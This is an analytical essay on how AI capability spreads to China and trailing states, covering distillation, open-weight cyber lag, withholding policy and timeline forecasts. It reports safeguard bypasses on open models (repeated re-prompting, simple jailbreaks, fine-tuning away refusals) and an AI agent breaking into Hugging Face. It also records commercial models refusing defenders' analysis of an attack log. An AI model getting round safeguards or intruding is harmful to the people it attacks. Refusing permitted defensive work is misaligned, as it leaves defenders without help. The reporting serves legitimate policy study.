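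The ministry is right that the practice is common. Thinking Machines, an American company, began fine-tuning its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The legal difference is that Moonshot publishes its models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors.

### How much of China's progress it explains

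The public evidence shows how much Chinese companies took from US models but not how much it improved their own. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice. It quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers as saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, similarly argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation.

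People who train open models tend to think distillation matters less. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. That is at least seven times the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, so it could have improved their models noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial, partly because adding another model's answers to the training data can make a model worse in ways that are hard to predict. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that distillation gives reasoning a good start, but that losing it would not greatly slow the Chinese companies.

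Distillation may also be losing importance as developers use more reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, explains that it helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good examples. The developer then does several rounds of filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to have distilled it into Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced about a month later.

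The agencies may have better information than outsiders, and the House committees received classified briefings. But both also have a political interest in showing that China's progress comes from copying American models. Lambert and Beren know how much work it takes to turn copied answers into a finished model, but they don't have inside information about Moonshot or Alibaba. Distillation probably puts China some months ahead of where it would otherwise be. It seems less likely to explain most of China's progress, because the companies would then not need so much compute of their own.

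### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The common assumption that distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but never past it is roughly true of pure imitation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who improved a Qwen model with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, AsiaOne reported.

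Developers usually do more than train a student model to imitate its teacher. If the teacher solves a problem only some of the time, developers can collect many of its attempts and train the student only on the correct ones. They can also combine several teachers with different strengths, then improve the student further through reinforcement learning. Interconnects gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which for a time was better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

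Moonshot may have done something similar. It unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro only 52 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the same level on the Progress Index. Epoch AI assumes a training run takes about three months, so Kimi probably learned from older, weaker models and then surpassed them. However, Moonshot could have added answers from newer models in the last weeks of fine-tuning.

A student model can surpass its teacher much more easily than a follower can surpass the leader, which usually has a better model by the time the student is ready. The leader can use the same techniques with more compute and with unreleased models as teachers. A follower that uses distillation could overtake a leader that slowed down or made a serious mistake, but only if its own research and reinforcement learning were good enough to take it beyond what distillation provides.

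### Whether withholding models stops it

If followers learn from the leader's models, the leader could try to prevent this by keeping its best models private or making them harder to copy. OpenAI has made its hidden reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

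A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

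Compute may be the bigger constraint even on learning from the leader's models. A US rule that took effect on November 19 limits how much advanced computing Chinese companies can rent abroad, and could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Lambert thought in February that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to block distillation.

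Moonshot's switch shows that withholding works only if every strong developer does it. A company that keeps selling access to its model can supply a follower that the others have shut out, and these companies earn much of their money from selling access. Followers also may not need the best model. Lambert reports that the makers of open reasoning models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

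The closest thing to a test of whether withholding a model holds followers back is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Withholding Mythos Preview evidently did not keep its abilities exclusive for long, but Z.ai could have learned from Fable 5, which was nearly as capable and had been public since June.

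*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, expects a complete cutoff to be a temporary setback and to hurt independent developers most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products. Calling the setback temporary seems right for ordinary times, when developers can make up a few lost months later.

In a short takeoff, followers might not have access to the leader's best models. A leader whose models were automating its research would also have more reason to keep them to itself. In Gan's model, with diffusion at full strength, a follower six months behind reaches about 0.35 on the capability index by the time the leader finishes an 18-month takeoff. Solving the same equations with half as much diffusion from the start puts the follower at about 0.22. With no diffusion, it ends just below 0, not quite able to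 automate machine learning engineering. Diffusion in the model covers everything a follower learns from the leader, including from published papers and departing employees, so withholding models would remove only part of it. Even so, premise 2 becomes stronger if leaders stop releasing their best models when takeoff begins.

### Whether Russia or a middle power could do the same

The imitation itself takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates the data for DeepSeek's distilled models at about 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through that data with a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. A single server with eight H100 chips could do this in about three days. Russia could certainly do this, and so could almost any middle power.

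The rest of the work takes far more computing. Interconnects reports that Olmo 3's developers used millions of chip-hours just to generate data with other models. A million chip-hours is equivalent to 114 chips running continuously for a year. The developers got much of this computing time from an American government supercomputer. A middle power with a good public supercomputer and a few dozen experienced researchers could therefore attempt something like Olmo 3, which is a respectable model but well short of the frontier.

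Competing with Moonshot or DeepSeek would take much more, and even DeepSeek has trouble finding enough suitable chips. According to Lawfare, it tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's processors, failed, and returned to Nvidia's after a long delay. Russia's shortages of chips and engineers would hold it back even more. France is better placed because Mistral already trains its own models, but it would still need more compute to match the Chinese companies.

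A trailing state that can't use American models as teachers could use Chinese open-weight ones instead. Its lag behind the United States would then be China's lag plus the time its own training took. If it only wanted a capable general model, it might as well run the Chinese one.

Distillation makes more sense for a trailing state that wants a specialized model, such as a small one for its own language or armed forces, because building one doesn't require catching up with the frontier. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI's models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Chinese military researchers have trained defense systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

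Stealing a model's weights would be faster than any of this, since the thief would get the whole model at once. But the thief would need the same expensive servers to run it, and many more chips to train a successor.

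## What a trailing state gains from models it can download

By downloading published weights, a trailing state can use AI that is only months behind the frontier, while remaining years behind in the AI it can build. This does little to help it win a race. But some dangers begin once anyone has a certain capability, and a six-month lag leaves only six months to prepare for them. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

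### What the state can do with the weights

Russia is years behind in building AI, but anyone there with enough servers can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put about three months behind the best public model. Washington or Beijing can end a state's subscription to a model hosted abroad. If the state runs a downloaded model instead, its prompts and answers stay on its own machines, and nobody abroad can alter the model, switch it off or take it back.

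The state can also fine-tune the model on its own language, laws or military manuals. Retraining every parameter of a model this large takes several times as much memory as running it, but some methods need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and a modest amount is often enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A company that hosts its own model can monitor and ban users, but it can't do this when the model runs on someone else's servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, therefore calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model irreversible.

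Users may not even need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have also found weak safeguards in other Chinese models.

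### What it still lacks

According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A ministry or national laboratory could afford this, but a small hospital could not. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much weaker model from 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

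The number of copies a state can run matters as well as the quality of the model. A state with a hundredth of the leader's chips can run only about a hundredth as many copies of the same model. That may be plenty for checking a power grid's software, but it would be a severe handicap in AI research, where the leader could run many thousands of copies at once.

The state also can't learn from the weights how to make the next model. Developers that publish weights often keep their training data, code and failed experiments private. And the state's access lag stays short only if companies in the frontier states keep publishing. If what matters is who leads during a takeoff, downloads barely weaken premise 2.

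### Dangers that don't depend on who is ahead

Military dominance depends on how a state's capabilities compare with its rivals'. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous largely regardless of what models others had. Cyberattack is somewhere in between, since defenders with better models can find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

For dangers like the key, defenders' exposure depends on how the lag compares with the time they need. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. If defenders need until the following January to protect themselves, they are exposed to the open-weight model for six months. If they need only until June, they are protected before it arrives.

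Faster progress makes this worse by shortening the lag, which gives defenders less time unless AI speeds up their work by as much. For example, a hospital may still need a year to replace its old computers.

These dangers could also arrive before a takeoff ends. If the leader's models gained a dangerous ability three months into an 18-month takeoff, and open-weight models followed six months later, every state with enough servers would have it at the halfway point. Someone who expects American and Chinese companies to settle the outcome would still have to worry about what everyone else did in the meantime.

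### How much warning there is in cyber

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

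AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to break into completely. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI combined the two tests to estimate a lag of four to seven months. It considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it may have slightly overestimated the lag because it did not try to maximize the open models' performance.

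The lag did not yet reflect the large jump that closed models had made in April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's results were an early indication of how quickly open models would follow. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes in July, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it broke into the whole network in one of its ten attempts.

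By October, GLM-5.3, the best open model, had almost caught up in cyber capabilities with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. It scored 160 on a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on constructing attacks. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, GPT-5.5 scored 162, and Mythos Preview scored 165. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use the earlier models' scores to estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, but they caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

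This lag looks longer than AISI's, but AISI measures from one release to another, whereas Epoch measures back from the present, which adds the time since the open model came out. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, when the same comparison would have given four to five months. The Decoder reports a third estimate in the same range, from Lyptus Research, which put open models about 5.7 months behind based on the length of hacking task that models can complete. Since that length has also been doubling every 5.7 months, closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as open models can.

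Defenders have used some of the warning time well. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But flaws must still be repaired after they are found, and publishing a repair can help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. These attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited a page the model had built (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked without human help, though the same approach failed against Chrome.

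Any government could afford that price. Each attempt at AISI's long network attacks cost even less, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Defenders already seem to be under strain. In late October, so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people began talking about "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize, but also saw the heavy load on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. After all, defenders now know about the flaws that were disclosed.

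### Biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. In biology, the best evidence comes from testing people rather than models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

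This result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. Laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, which a chatbot can't easily supply. But 153 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and a trailing state can now download much stronger models than the ones in the trial. A state with a weapons program would also employ trained biologists, who weren't in the trial. They already have the manual skills and might use AI for planning or design instead. So an amateur probably reaches the dangerous threshold later in biology than in cyber, but the trial doesn't show how much later, or whether professionals have already reached it.

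### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper, which models the choice mathematically, shows that keeping a dangerous model private may delay defenders rather than attackers, even if publishing is irreversible and withholding seems safer. A foreign intelligence agency that can't have the model may steal it, distill it or find a similar one, while the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software may have to wait.

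The model has three groups: capable attackers, such as states and organized criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders. While the developer withholds its AI model, defenders and capable attackers each find a substitute after a random delay. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. Its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt), so publication would add that much to its chance of having the capability by then.

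Commey's example sets λ at 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds the model | How much publication raises the chance of access after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 12.6 months | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100 percentage points |

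In this case, withholding a model delays opportunistic attackers most, then defenders, then capable attackers. So Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. That decision also depends on how much harm opportunists would do, how well defenders would use the model, and how much it matters that nobody can withdraw a published model. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, which is also possible, publication helps capable attackers more than it helps defenders.

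An incident in July 2026 supports the concern about defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and left a record of more than 17,000 actions. Staff first tried to analyze the record with commercial models, which refused because it contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. The intruder, however, was mainly an unreleased OpenAI research model running in a test with reduced safeguards.

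Developers can also compromise by giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later. For the head start to work, defenders must deploy their protection before the model becomes public and before attackers find a substitute. If they deploy at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the capable attackers' rate. The same formula can show what the current cyber lag is worth, if the arrival of a comparable open-weight model counts as publication. With Commey's rates, under which defenders need about five months on average, a four-month head start succeeds half the time and a seven-month one 63 percent of the time. If defenders needed a year on average, the chances would be about 25 and 35 percent. Speeding up repairs from a year to five months therefore helps more than stretching the lag from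 four months to seven.

In the main example, the best policy is a head start followed by publication with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and permanent withholding is third. The inputs are illustrative, and the ranking depends heavily on them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and withholding was the best policy in 18 percent of them. That share fell to 8 percent when the inputs varied over a narrower range and rose to 32 percent over a wider one. The model is more useful for working out what to measure than for making publication decisions.

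Withholding a model from a state changes nothing if the state already has one that is equally good. Russia can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American company that withholds its own model denies Russia only what that model can do beyond Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Where to reduce the danger

Those who favor concentrating on the frontier states can reasonably reply that only a handful of companies can make a dangerous open-weight model, even though dozens of governments and many more private groups could run one. Influencing those companies before they publish is much easier than supervising everyone who downloads the result. Commey points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained, and that China's rules for AI services do not apply to copies abroad.

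Developers have begun to take some precautions. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the published model solved 81 percent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33 percent, so they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. A model that is good at programming will evidently be fairly good at hacking, even if its developer leaves material on cyberattacks out of its training. A state's own hackers could also try to restore the lost skills by fine-tuning the model.

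One company's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't follow. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so anyone looking for a hacking tool could download that instead. Moonshot also says it aims only to avoid publishing weights that would push the frontier of cyber capability further, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That would still allow it to release models with any cyber capability that closed models already have, including capabilities that are safe only because a closed model's developer can monitor its users.

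Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given such a reason, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay evidently did not produce working safeguards. A government could set one standard for all these companies, and Beijing has shown some interest in doing so. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities.

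Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions and the Chinese government's largely determine what every trailing state can download. This strengthens the case for governance work on China even on the shortest timelines, which would otherwise favor working only on the United States.

Controls on publication would only delay the danger, however, because developers elsewhere would eventually reach the same capabilities. Defenders would have to use the extra months to prepare, and much of that work is local. American companies can repair the large share of the world's software that they write, but people in each country have to install the repairs in its hospitals and power stations. For this kind of danger, some effort in trailing states is worthwhile even if timelines are short.

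## How longer timelines change which states matter

If transformative AI is ten or twenty years away instead of two, China becomes much more likely to lead. A third state could also reach the frontier, but only if its effective compute grew faster than the leaders' for many years. The leaders currently outspend everyone else by a wide margin. Longer timelines also make a few trailing states more important, even though they will probably never build frontier AI, because their exports affect how fast China can make its own chips.

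### What forecasters expect

Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because people are forecasting different events, none of which is exactly transformative AI.

The earliest event is the arrival of an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's term for an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

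In one of the group's methods, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies, a gain of 100 percent, and that this gain doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would make coding about 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900 percent. Reaching that gain would take just over four doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, it would happen around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027, but the employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

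Other forecasts concern what comes after coding. Kokotajlo gave a date for the full automation of AI research in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) relays Christiano's forecast, the most alarming of these, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

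In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
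| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Median: end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
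| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median: 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median: 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median: 2050 |

The forecasts also make different assumptions. Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody slows AI development down. The Institute's medians assume that AI reaches the milestone this century, so they don't reflect any doubt about whether it will.

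Differences in definitions and conditions don't explain the whole spread in forecasts. The Institute's milestone is easier than Patel's because its benchmark is a 90th-percentile professional rather than the best expert in the field, but its medians are at least 17 years later. Its panels answered before the progress in mathematics that helped change Patel's mind, but informed people still disagree by decades, and a different state could be leading by the end of that range.

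### Who leads in 2027, 2035 and 2045

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), also known as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three possible dates for the full automation of AI research. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely ahead, most governments and industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement covers it.

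In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but there is a substantial chance that China does, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken the American companies that lead today. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at its present level. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

Takeoff is probably faster if it comes earlier. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. The fastest of these feedback loops, software, is likely to be automated first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software improvements, while a later one would depend more on factories. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, both the wait for takeoff and takeoff itself will be long. A slower takeoff helps followers even if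 their lag stays the same, as Gan's model showed.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how likely a decisive strategic advantage would be in the three scenarios.

| Full automation of AI research | Taylor: US gains the advantage | Taylor: China gains it | MacAskill: any country gains it | MacAskill: US beats China to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 85% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| By 2035 | 55% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
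| By 2045 | 35% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

No third country appears in these estimates, even for 2045. But MacAskill's estimate of the chance that nobody gains a decisive advantage rises from 10 percent to 40. If nobody does, France or India could influence the outcome without having built the best AI, because no single power could overrule them.

The note is mainly about leverage. It distinguishes work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup. The value of the first kind is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of the second is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

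To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities:

- that power does not end up with fewer than 20 people;
- that no other global catastrophe occurs;
- that enough people with good values have influence;
- that they do not then go wrong, for example by fixing their values too early or failing to bargain with others.

Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29 percent more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

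Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent. The note attributes the decline after 2035 mainly to the influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. But the last factor drops the most in Taylor's figures, and there Taylor also worries that AI will change people's values in ways they would not endorse. Both authors say that estimates made on another day could have put 2027 first, so the ranking deserves little weight.

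People who already know the field and can start immediately probably reduce takeover risk most on short timelines, because talent is then scarcer than money. Funders can do more on longer timelines because new organizations take years to build. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. In a slower takeoff, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought therefore suggests that direct work focus on the early end of a two-to-ten-year range and funding on the later end. It tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover plan for dates like 2045.

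A funder who follows this advice should take China more seriously than someone preparing for 2027 would, and should start early, because building a strong AI safety field there will take a long time. But the note also expects the AI safety community to lose influence if the leading projects move to China or come under government control. On long timelines, China may become more important but remain very hard to influence, which is a problem for premise 4.

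One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead, and asked whether it assumes reversion to the mean. The objection is mostly fair. The note says that China may learn to make advanced chips and may be better at expanding industrial production quickly, but the note offers no evidence of how soon either would happen.

### What could bring new states to the frontier

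China's prospects depend largely on photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometer generation, which the Taiwanese company TSMC began producing in 2018. More advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines could enter large-scale commercial use.

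The global industry took 23 years to go from a research consortium in 1997 to commercial production with EUV in 2020. At the same pace, China would reach commercial production in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. China's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's demonstration tools from 2006 or 2008, which suggests a somewhat earlier range of 2037 to 2039. For DUV machines that can make 7-nanometer chips, the two methods together give a range of 2032 to 2038.

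China could be faster than ASML was. It can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former employees and steal its secrets, and a state fund is seeking to invest $48 billion in semiconductors, including lithography. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's, and its chipmakers avoid domestic machines when they can get foreign ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that China has begun making immersion DUV machines in small numbers, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes 130 a year. This is progress, but ASML needed years to turn its early machines into ones chipmakers could rely on.

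China may therefore have plenty of domestic 7-nanometer chips by 2035, but probably not the most advanced ones until closer to 2045. This fits the order of Taylor's and MacAskill's scenarios. If China led in 2035, the reason would probably be imported chips, large numbers of older chips, or better methods.

The Netherlands also matters more on longer timelines. The Dutch government controls exports of the DUV machines that China still imports, and blocking them would take years to fully affect China's chip supply. A block that would do little in a 2027 scenario could therefore do a great deal in a 2035 one.

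Few other states could follow China's route, and most would have to buy their chips. A country that started today and moved at the global industry's pace would not reach commercial EUV production until 2049.

Cheaper training alone will not let trailing states catch up, because the leaders benefit from it too. Under the lag formula, a state that keeps the same fraction of the leader's effective compute stays the same number of months behind, whether it has two years or twenty.

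A group of states could increase its share by pooling money. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) works out what a joint frontier project would take. He was responding to a June 2026 American export-control order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Leicht argues that if the best AI brings decisive power and Washington is this unpredictable, states without their own frontier AI will be at the mercy of those that have it.

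Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centers to house them, and about $25 billion would buy the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral. The most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, though Leicht doubts that they would risk their ties with Washington. A single company would build the models, and the member governments would own it in return for bearing most of the early risk, as governments did with Airbus.

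Rich democracies could afford such a project but might not be able to carry it out. Leicht told Reed (2026) that it would need American chips and, at least initially, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen and expects its cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a coalition that waited three years would need $1.1 trillion, so longer timelines help such a project only if it starts soon.

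Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a more modest effort. It concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of AI, from chips to applications, and that middle powers should aim for enough independence to keep their bargaining power. They would share large training runs and computing, and concentrate on AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as price. They could adapt an American or Chinese open-weight model if it would do the job.

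Current projects are far too small for Leicht's plan. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, intends to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. These are newer than Blackwell chips, but Noetra would have less than 1 percent as many chips as Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and the Korean models are not as good as the best from either country. Brookings thinks even its own plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, but the most plausible European and national programs can provide only tens of billions.

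The United States might also object to a modest project. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. According to a draft State Department letter obtained by Reuters, members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The draft targeted a Chinese-led organization, but its wording could also cover a middle-power coalition.

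A new way of building AI could make the leaders' chips and experience less valuable. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to help middle powers, because a developer with more compute and talent would probably find the new method first. The odds must be better over twenty years than over two, but followers would still need time to build on a discovery before the leaders adopted it. An AI winter, a period when progress and investment decline, might help followers more. The leaders would have less money to spend, while everyone else could keep learning from the leaders' earlier work.

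### Why more years could widen the gap

More time also lets the leaders' advantages build up. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, argues that middle powers cannot catch up in a free market because leadership in AI reinforces itself. Good models help build better ones, revenue pays for more compute, and users provide data that helps attract more users. Governments might respond by protecting their own AI companies, but their other industries would then have worse AI than foreign competitors and would need protection too.

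Recent spending supports this view. US private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported total, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American technology companies expect to make a combined $700 billion or more in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

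Leads could also compound outside AI companies. Leicht told Reed that discovering a new material a few months early hardly matters if the product takes 24 months to reach the market. But as factories become more automated, the leader could patent the discovery, test the product and feed the results back into its AI before its competitors had started.

A Forethought essay on how middle powers can avoid being left behind is just as doubtful about catching up, which it says "seems very hard", so it advises against building a rival. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce as much as 99 percent of the world's output.

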